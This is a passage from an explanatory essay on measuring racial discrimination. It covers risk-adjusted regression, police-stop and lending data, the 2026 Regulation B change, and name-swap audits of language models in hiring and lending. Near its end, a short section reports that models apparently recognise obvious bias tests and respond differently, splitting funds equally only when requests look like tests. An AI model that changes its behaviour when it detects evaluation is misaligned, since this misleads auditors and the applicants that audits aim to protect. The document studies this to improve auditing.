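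Included-variable bias can also conceal intentional discrimination. Lenders once refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would have found no racial gap, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Leaving out every suspect covariate is not a solution, since a ZIP code, for example, may carry information about both race and risk. Jung and colleagues propose using each covariate only to the extent that it predicts what the decision-maker is legitimately trying to achieve. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. The analyst first uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of defaulting on a loan. She then compares decisions for people of different races with the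 same estimated risk, ignoring all their other characteristics. Last, she tests how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. The second step uses the model

log-odds of the decision = θ_race + g(estimated risk)

where g is a curve that the analyst chooses to suit the data, and θ_race measures the racial gap that remains among people with equal risk.

In the bank branch example, having an account does not predict repayment, so it does not affect estimated risk. If applicants of both races are otherwise equally likely to repay, the full 16-point gap remains.

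Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. An officer may frisk a stopped pedestrian if the officer suspects they have a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

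| What the analysts controlled for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| All recorded covariates | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for every covariate removed most of the gap, while controlling for risk made it larger than the raw gap. The gap grew after controlling for risk because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians). The regression with every covariate treated reasons such as "furtive movements" as justification, although officers recorded them more often for some races than others and they did little to predict a weapon.

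The researchers also simulated a dataset in which officers ignored race but still relied on these poor predictors. The regression with every covariate found almost no racial gap, correctly indicating that officers did not use race. The risk-adjusted regression recovered the true gaps among people of equal risk, with odds ratios of 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians.

The method can still suffer from omitted-variable bias. Officers find weapons only on people they frisk, so the analyst must estimate everyone else's risk from those cases. If officers notice something unrecorded, such as a suspicious answer, the people they frisk may be more dangerous than others who look the same in the data. Jung and colleagues imagined a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even with such a factor, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had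 higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians of equal risk. To check that tripling was severe enough, they deleted 20 variables describing the stop's circumstances from the simulated data. The range of estimates still included the true gaps.

An older approach, the outcome test, does not require estimating each person's risk. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than the white applicants it approves. But the test can wrongly indicate that a fair lender discriminates. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank lends to anyone above 90%. Its Black borrowers repay more often, even though it applies the same standard to everyone. Risk-adjusted regression avoids this error by comparing people at the same level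 of risk.

Adjusting for estimated risk requires a decision with a clear goal and an accurate record of whether the decision met it. Frisks have an unusually clear goal, which is to find weapons, and officers record whether they found any. If the outcome is rearrest, and police watch one group more closely, the estimated risks will include the effects of that policing. The result can also depend on how the analyst weights each risk level when averaging. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order reversed at high risk, so which group fared worse overall depends on the weights.

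### Records that begin after an earlier decision

An analyst can unintentionally control for a product of discrimination when the records include only people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. In 2020, Knox and his co-authors raised this objection to research on police violence. Suppose officers encounter 100 white and 100 Black civilians, and 20 in each group are doing something serious. The officers stop everyone who is doing something serious. They also stop 40 of the other 80 Black civilians, but none of the other 80 white civilians. They use force in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the rest.

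Officers used force against 14 of the 100 Black civilians they encountered and 10 of the 100 white civilians. But the records show force in 14 of 60 stops of Black civilians (23%) and 10 of 20 stops of white civilians (50%), so officers seem to treat Black civilians more gently. If the records include the seriousness of the conduct, an analyst can compare the serious stops separately and will find no gap. But she will have no white civilians to compare with the other 40 Black civilians, 4 of whom experienced force in a stop that would not have happened if they had been white.

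According to Gaebler and colleagues, Knox and his co-authors conclude that researchers cannot estimate the effects they want from such records without implausible assumptions, such as no discrimination in the earlier decision. Gaebler and colleagues reply that an arrest comes before the prosecutor perceives the arrestee's race. They prove that Knox and his co-authors' conditions are sufficient but not necessary for estimating the second-stage effect. They accept that the timing argument is harder to apply when the same officer makes both decisions, since it is difficult to imagine the officer's perception of race changing between the stop and the use of force.

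The timing argument is convincing for a classifier as long as the auditor has all of its inputs. If she lacks some, unfair recruitment of applicants becomes a problem again, because it can make Black and white applicants differ in those inputs.

Even a sound comparison of similar cases does not show whether the decisions were worth making. Among 1,637 drug-possession cases in Gaebler and colleagues' data, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly identical rates. But of the 748 people charged, 62% were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues argue that if prosecuting these offences does not serve the community's goals, the burden on Black residents is unjustified, even though prosecutors treated similar cases alike.

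### What the law allows a lender to hold fixed

Under US law, disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker treats someone worse because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that does not mention race harms one racial group disproportionately and without adequate justification, whatever its intention. To test for disparate treatment, analysts usually control for everything that might have influenced the decision, apart from obvious proxies for race. To test for disparate impact, Jung and colleagues would control for a covariate only to the extent that it predicts risk. The bank that favours its own account holders would pass the test for disparate treatment but fail the one for disparate impact.

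Fair-lending examiners in the United States have long used comparative file review to look for disparate treatment. They take applications that a lender refused from one racial group and look for approved applications from another group that were no stronger. They concentrate on borderline cases, where staff have the most discretion. Suppose a bank refused a Black applicant whose debt payments took 44% of her income, but approved a white applicant with the same credit score whose payments took 46%. The examiner would ask the bank to explain. If the bank cited the white applicant's large savings, an omitted covariate, the examiner could check whether savings had also helped Black applicants with high debts.

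The rules on disparate impact in lending changed in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended to race in 1976, bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that Regulation B, which implements the Act, had said since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning a ban on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, replaced the effects test with a statement that the Act does not provide for one. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date.

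The new rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), still prohibits some neutral criteria. A lender may not use a proxy for race that someone designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of their race. But a model can learn a proxy from its training data without anyone intending it. Under the rule's wording, a lender that uses such a model appears to break the law only if someone chose or kept the proxy for that purpose. The rule also bars lenders from using race as a variable in a credit-scoring system, so any system that complies will pass a flip test.

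The CFPB argues that the Act's text prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and, unlike some other civil-rights laws, has no language about the effects of a policy. It also worries that the effects test encouraged lenders to take race into account to avoid liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Many opponents cited the statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many also said that disparate-impact liability was becoming more important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence.

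The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what a law means. For now, federal regulators are unlikely to bring a disparate-impact case. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley.

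Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has recognised them under federal employment law and, since 2015, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expected the change mainly to affect credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and noted that state laws had not changed. Jung and colleagues mention Illinois and California as states whose disparate-impact laws are broader than federal law. The bank that favours its own account holders could thus face a disparate-impact claim over its mortgages under federal law, but on the CFPB's reading, a claim over its credit cards would be possible only under state law.

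## Changing race directly in the model's input

An auditor who can run the classifier herself does not need to find a comparable applicant of another race. She submits the same file twice, changing only what signals race, so neither differences between applicants nor hidden variables can distort the comparison. For file i, the effect of race is

dᵢ = f(xᵢ, b) − f(xᵢ, w)

where f is the classifier and xᵢ is everything else in the file. The average of dᵢ is the all-else-equal contrast for the files she tested.

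Most recent audits of this kind examine large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions. An employer can give a model a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Résumés rarely state race, but names can suggest it, so auditors repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with a model in place of the employer.

### Cases, signals and repeated runs

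The auditor first needs base cases to alter. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. Whether the cases are real or invented, many should be borderline. If a model would recommend interviewing an outstanding candidate under any name, testing that candidate reveals little about how it treats the rest.

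She then chooses how to signal race. If the file has a race field, she can change that. Otherwise she can change the name, or add a detail such as membership of a Black college's alumni network. She needs several names for each group, because an individual name may affect the model's score for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. With two names per group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many résumés she tests. With 50 names per group, that minimum falls to 0.4 points.

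Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model approves a borderline file in 70% of runs, regardless of the name on it. Two runs will disagree 42% of the time, and an auditor who runs each version once could mistake this for an effect of race. She can run unchanged files twice to measure how often answers change by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) calls this rate the noise floor and cites a study of clinical decisions in which it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero reduces the problem but does not always remove it. Random changes go in both directions, so they inflate the share of decisions that change but do not bias the average of dᵢ.

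Finally, she analyses the two versions of each file as a pair, using McNemar's test for yes-or-no decisions or the average difference for scores. Two controls help interpret the result. Swapping one white name for another shows how much a new name changes the output when race stays the same, and planting a difference of known size shows whether the audit would detect it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used both. Its method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

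### Name swaps in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for entry-level jobs from 6,006 real advertisements, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black (percentage points) |
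|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names more than human recruiters did in a large field experiment, where the gap was 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference.

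These averages understate how often a name changed a decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two members of 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The reported gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and about 1,460 the white one, though some of the differences may be noise. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a more extreme case, based on nearly a million language-model summaries of 1,073 résumés. The name affected how favourably a summary described the applicant, but no group had a consistent advantage, so an audit that reports only average gaps would miss the effect.

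Larger gaps appear when prompts resemble a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no racial gap. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. When the prompt used Meta's details, three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all their tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black and female candidates.

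Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal changed one model's decision. The model's stated reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading a model's explanations can miss bias that changing the input reveals.

Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial differences in the responses of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on each of 36 invented profiles, 12 each for hiring, consumer credit and emergency medical care, and sent the models 40,726 requests. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the interval only just excluded zero.

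### Stated race and names in lending

In lending, the clearest effects go against Black applicants. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took real mortgage applications from the HMDA records and experimentally assigned each one a race and credit score. Their main model was GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old. For applicants with average credit scores, it recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often if the application said "Black" instead of "white". For those with low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval.

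The model also recommended interest rates averaging 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from three companies. Disparities also appeared when they signalled race by name or city, though the city result is harder to interpret because location can affect a loan's risk for other reasons. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 percentage points.

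In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models acted as loan officers and received the applicant's race directly. With a simple prompt, the recommended interest rate changed with race in 51% of simulated cases. The differences were smaller and less frequent when the prompt gave more financial detail, possibly because models rely more on race when they have little other information.

### Why the audits disagree

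Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training methods moved models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and other audits of GPT-3.5 found different results. Gaebler, Goel and their co-authors found that GPT-3.5 rated minority teaching applicants slightly higher than white ones. They gave it whole applications and asked for a summary, then ratings from 1 to 5, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it short profiles and required a one-word answer. The task or the material may therefore have mattered as much as the model's age.

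Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, directly tested the effect of task format, using invented requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. When 14 models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white applicants and Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower than white applicants, and there was no clear difference between Black and white applicants. These effects are tiny, but an auditor's conclusion about whether the models favour Asian or white applicants would depend on which format the auditor used.

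Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical care and did not find it. After collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's for Black applicants in hiring rankings, but not in the other two settings. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial effect they measured in the rankings. An auditor who asks for rankings should therefore vary the order of the applicants.

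Their null result is also limited because they used short, plain prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with plain prompts, and found large gaps only after adding details about an employer. This difference in prompt detail may also explain why an instruction against bias worked for Bowen and colleagues but failed for Karvonen and Marks. The lending results conflict too. Bowen and colleagues used older models and mostly stated race outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and only names. The studies differ in too many ways to determine which difference mattered.

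Stating race does not always produce a gap. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, using both stated race and names. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid decisions, their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so the lack of a significant result there is weak evidence that no gap exists.

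Differences between configurations were far larger than any between patients. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. An audit of a model under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves at a hospital or employer that gives it different instructions.

### Using an audit study to check training labels

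A classifier trained on discriminatory hiring decisions can look accurate when developers test it against similar decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this problem with data from an earlier experiment on age, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings. In the data used in the paper, employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones.

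The experimenters made the résumés comparable, so callback rates should have been equal if employers had ignored age. The researchers trained a random forest to predict callbacks, then changed each applicant's age in its input to estimate how much age had affected the decision. This is in effect a flip test on a model of the employers. The researchers then used these estimates to change some younger applicants' callbacks to refusals and some older applicants' refusals to callbacks until the two groups' callback rates matched.

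They then examined a common remedy, deleting refused older applicants from the training data until callback rates are equal. They measured false-positive rates, the share of applicants labelled as refusals whom the classifier selected.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Classifier | Younger rate minus older (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some older refusals deleted | Employers' decisions | Random forest | −3.1 |
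| Some older refusals deleted | Repaired | Random forest | +4.2 |
| Some older refusals deleted | Repaired | Neural network | +9.5 |
| Repaired | Repaired | Random forest | +1.7 |

The first classifier seems to favour older applicants slightly when judged by the employers' decisions, but it favours younger ones when judged by the repaired labels. Equal callback rates in the training data can therefore hide discrimination that better labels would reveal.

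The exact figures are less trustworthy because they depend on which labels the researchers changed. As printed, their procedure changes the refusals of the older applicants who would have gained least from being younger, although by their own reasoning it should change the refusals of those who would have gained most. The 1.7-point gap is also flattering, since the same repair method produced both the training and test labels. The classifiers were also weak, with AUCs below 0.6 (0.5 is guessing), which is unsurprising because the experimenters had deliberately made the résumés similar.

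### Applicant-tracking systems

Many employers use applicant-tracking systems to score or rank applications before a recruiter reads them. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires an annual audit of such software, but comparing selection rates between groups, as the audit does, cannot show whether race changed a particular person's result.

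Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking every decision with two queries. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, resets them to the values of the group with the higher success rate, and scores the file again. The shift is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the system's score, x is the original file and x′ is the file after the reset. The auditor flags a decision if the reset moves the score across the cut-off, and reviews the largest shifts first.

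Barach tested the method on Adult and COMPAS, neither of which contains hiring decisions. On Adult, reviewing 5% of decisions caught 55% of the people who were denied a favourable result because of the listed features, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. The two queries already identify every such person, which makes this result less impressive. Since the method resets sex, race and age together, a flag does not by itself show that race mattered. Barach also reports an average shift of +7.5 points for Adult's privileged group, which is puzzling because anyone who already has all the baseline values should have a shift of zero.

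The test does not cover features missing from the auditor's list. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups' success rates closer together but did not equalise them, because education and the other features that Barach counted as merit were still associated with race, sex or age.

A language model that writes résumés for an audit can also alter an applicant's apparent qualifications when it changes the demographic signal. Yashwant and colleagues faced this risk in their résumé-ranking audit, which did not vary race. To limit it, they had the model write a neutral résumé first and then change one characteristic. They also recommend using different families of model to write and rank the résumés, in case a model ranks résumés in its own style higher. Swapping only the name is safer, because every other word stays the same.

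### What names and other signals tell a model

Changing an applicant's name changes more than their apparent race. First names go in and out of fashion, so a name can suggest the applicant's age. It can also suggest social class or a foreign upbringing. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they cannot separate race from the class associations of the names they used. An auditor can choose Black and white names that people rate as similar in class, age and foreignness, but cannot match them on everything a model may have learned about those names.

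A model may also fail to connect a name with race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave models first names common among Black Americans and asked them to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of prompts, depending on the list of names, and Llama-3.1 for between 4.7% and 11.2%. Both did so 99% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black. In the teaching audit, however, models usually identified the intended race more than 90% of the time. Gaebler and his co-authors chose names strongly associated with a race and substituted them throughout a long application, while Tonneau and colleagues used only first names and allowed the answer "unknown".

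If a model seldom infers race from names, changing the name may have a small effect even when race has a large one. Suppose that inferring that an applicant is Black lowers a model's score by 10 points, but the model infers this from only one Black name in ten. If it never infers this from white names, and the names affect the score in no other way, changing a white name to a Black one lowers the score by 1 point on average. Stating the applicant's race avoids this problem, but real applications seldom state it, and a model may respond more cautiously when one does.

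The direction of a measured racial gap can even depend on how race is signalled. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law to three models, signalling race by name, direct statement, earlier conversations or dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. About a third of the time, an auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one supported by the majority of signals.

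Dialect gave the most distinctive results, but changing the dialect also changes the wording of the request. OLMo-2 never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers to that dialect differed more from its answers to standard English than the other models' did. The wording can therefore affect the answer even when the model does not identify the user's race. People who write in that dialect are still treated better or worse as a result, but an auditor cannot attribute the difference to race alone.

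Karvonen and Marks also signalled race through college affiliations. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, either at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but the researchers had separate evidence that race played a part. Using other data, they found a pattern in the models' internal calculations that distinguished Black from white applicants. Neutralising that pattern greatly reduced the gap between the two groups of colleges.

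### Unrealistic files and recognisable tests

Some altered files resemble no real applicant. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts with incomes chosen at random between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans between $200,000 and $1 million, so an applicant earning $40,000 could request $1 million. Karvonen and Marks's alumni line could appear on a résumé listing a degree from a different college. Changing only the race field in a real file can also create a combination that never occurs among the bank's applicants.

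When an edited file resembles no real applicant, the output still shows how the classifier behaves, but it may not affect anyone. Suppose an auditor changes the race in white applicants' files to Black. In 5% of the files, no real Black applicant has a similar profile, and the change lowers the approval rate by 40 percentage points. In the rest, it has no effect. The average effect is −2 points, even though no actual Black applicant was denied a loan because of race. The auditor should therefore report results separately for files with and without real counterparts in the other group, using the same overlap check as in matching.

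A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In one of Lukk's tasks, models divided $10,000 among several people asking for help. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different circumstances, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap in funding rose from $36 to $121. Lukk paired each racial group with each set of circumstances equally often, so the circumstances alone should not have favoured any group.

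Lukk suggests that models recognise the obvious comparisons as tests of bias, or have learned to treat such prompts carefully. However, some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averages the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance differences do not cancel out, while equal splits contain no chance differences.

Vohra and Ravikiran offer another reason for caution. Models in their study ranked otherwise identical applications equally, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked later what such requests were for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the ties arose because the applications had the same content or because the requests were obviously tests, since the two always occurred together. An auditor can submit each version in a separate session, so the model never receives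 both together.

### When real applicants tell the auditor more

Name swaps are uninformative if an employer deletes names from résumés before the model scores them. If the model then favours applicants from colleges with few Black students, Black applicants may still get fewer interviews. Gaebler and his co-authors therefore describe such experiments as a conservative measure of disparate impact. To find this disparity, the auditor needs to compare real applicants with similar qualifications, without matching them on college.

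An auditor also needs real applicants to check whether later outcomes justified a decision, because invented applicants and altered copies of real ones have no outcomes of their own. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) uses 125,345 applications for three-year loans from a lender that automates both approval and pricing. The data include every risk variable the lender used and, for the loans it made, the monthly repayments. With such records, an auditor can examine whether Black and white borrowers with the same predicted risk repaid at the same rate.

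Bowen and colleagues combined the two approaches. Among real mortgage borrowers, they found no significant difference in delinquency rates between Black and white borrowers. After controlling for credit risk, they also found no racial gap in either the lenders' interest rates or those recommended by models without access to race. When they told the models each borrower's actual race, the models recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers. The altered applications had shown that race could change a recommendation, and the repayment records contained no evidence that the higher rates reflected a greater risk of default.

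Records can also capture steps that an auditor misses by querying a model directly. A bank may add its own instructions to a commercial model, fill in missing data before scoring, or let staff overrule the result. The auditor should submit altered applications through the bank's whole system if she can. Otherwise, matched applicants who went through that system are better evidence of how the bank treats people than direct queries to the model.

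## Whether race can be separated from the covariates held fixed

Matching applicants and editing a file both assume that race is distinct from the covariates and can change while they stay fixed. Several philosophers and legal scholars reject this. If being Black in the United States partly consists of living in certain neighbourhoods, attending certain schools and facing a certain risk of arrest, an auditor who holds those things fixed removes part of what she wants to study.

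Kohler-Hausmann (2019) takes the title *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* from a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. She accepts that disguises and invented résumés get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but objects to the idea of race behind them. She holds that race is a social construction, as most academics say they believe. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories, and skin colour or a name only marks who belongs to them. A study that changes the mark and keeps everything else the same therefore treats the mark as if it were race.

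Lily Hu, a philosopher who has developed the objection with Kohler-Hausmann, asks in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) why experimenters compare the names Greg and Jamal rather than Katie and Claire. An employer who preferred Katies for no reason would be as irrational as one who preferred Gregs, but only the preference for Gregs looks like racial discrimination, because of the history and social meaning behind the names.

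Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes an act and judges it, as "chivalry" and "piety" do. Anyone who calls a decision discriminatory relies on an account of what the racial categories are and on a moral view of what is fair given those categories. She considers the résumé experiment evidence of discrimination because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, but she denies that it isolated an effect of race.

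Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the objection to perceived race. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. Changing the hat also changes what the waving means to the viewers. Those who see the pointed hat see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself.

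Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works in a similar way when a prosecutor reads a file. Suppose two arrestees, one Black and one white, have no prior arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest will find the clean record more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. If police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location will be surprising only for the white arrestee. Matching the files on these facts makes them differ in how surprising they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore replace the usual contrast between Y(b, x) and Y(w, x) with one between Y(b, bx) and Y(w, wx), where bx is the record x understood as a Black person's record.

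Interpreting a gap between such files requires a judgement about fairness. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. This is discrimination against white people only if prosecutors should ignore that heavier policing gives Black people longer records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same difficulty about the charging study by Gaebler and colleagues, who separated discrimination by prosecutors from the effects of earlier discrimination. The two are hard to separate if earlier discrimination shaped what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the assumptions about race and fairness that empirical tests require, but they do not oppose the tests themselves.

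A classifier can learn that the same covariate predicts different outcomes for different races. Suppose a risk model that receives race has learned that a clean record is a better sign for a Black defendant than for a white one. It will then give a Black defendant with a clean record a lower risk score than a white defendant with the same covariates. The difference f(x, b) − f(x, w) is still well defined and includes this effect, but it does not show whether the model is unfair to the white defendant. The objection that race cannot be separated from the covariates is more damaging for a model with no race field, because the difference is then zero by definition, even if the model relies heavily on neighbourhood and schooling.

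### Jamal's white counterpart

Letting the covariates change with race avoids treating race as a mere label, but someone then has to decide how much they change. Hu illustrates this problem in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). In her example, Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at Pomona High School, which is mostly Black. To judge whether an employer treated him fairly, an auditor might compare him with any of three white students.

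| White counterpart | School | Grade average | What changes besides the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.70 | Nothing |
| Greg 1 | Pomona | 3.90 | Grades, by the racial gap at Pomona |
| Greg 2 | Diamond Ranch, mostly white | 3.82 | School, and grades by the national racial gap |

Whether an employer passes the test can depend on which counterpart is chosen. Suppose an employer ignores race and calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.8. Neither Jamal nor Greg gets a call, so the employer passes the all-else-equal test. Greg 1 and Greg 2 both get calls, so the employer fails if either of them is the right counterpart. With a cut-off of 3.85, only Greg 1 gets a call, so the employer fails only if Greg 1 is the right counterpart.

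Hu argues that we cannot use causal facts to decide which Greg to use, because the gap at one school is as real as the national gap. She also doubts that the causal calculation adds anything. If its results match the analyst's view of what is fair, they only repeat that view, and if they don't, the analyst will change her mind about which effects of race are unfair.

An analyst can decide that the effects of a hostile school should not count against an applicant without knowing which hiring decisions violate that principle, so calculating the effect of race tells her something new. But she cannot work out from the principle how many grade points to add to offset the school's effects. In *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Jessica Hullman explains that an auditor who wants to remove only the unfair effects of race would match a Black student with white students who have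 higher grades, and that experts would first have to agree on which effects are unfair and in which population to measure them.

### Possible worlds in which Nora is not Latina

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that a claim about what would have happened if a person's race had been different needs an account of what race is and a rule for choosing which imagined situations count.

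The rule matters because philosophers usually analyse such claims by comparing possible worlds. In David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which X happens. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that likeness is vague, and that the same claim can be true or false depending on how the worlds are ranked.

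In one of their examples, a lender refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000, but would have approved her if she had earned $60,000. Suppose the lender looks only at income. Whether Nora would have received the loan if she were not Latina then depends on what else would have been different. If she still earned $40,000, the lender would refuse her. If she also had the career that her ethnicity kept her from having, she might earn $60,000 and get the loan. Both of these possible worlds resemble ours in some ways, and we cannot tell from the lender's records which is closer.

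Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of race: that races are biological groups, that they do not exist, and that they are social constructions. They argue that Kusner and colleagues' condition of counterfactual fairness probably fits only the biological view, which they reject as outdated. But their argument depends on misreading the condition as holding everything about a person fixed except her race. The definition holds only her background factors fixed and lets race affect the rest. The Nora who earns $60,000 is the kind of person it covers, and a constructivist has no obvious reason to rule her out.

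Their practical advice still holds despite this mistake. They list questions that designers should answer before using a counterfactual, including which account of race the designers have adopted, whom they consulted about it, why their standard of similarity is appropriate, and whether the answer would change under another method. In a matched audit, the standard of similarity consists of the list of covariates and the differences permitted between matched people, so the auditor has already answered some of these questions, even if she hasn't thought about them.

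### Components of race and signals of race

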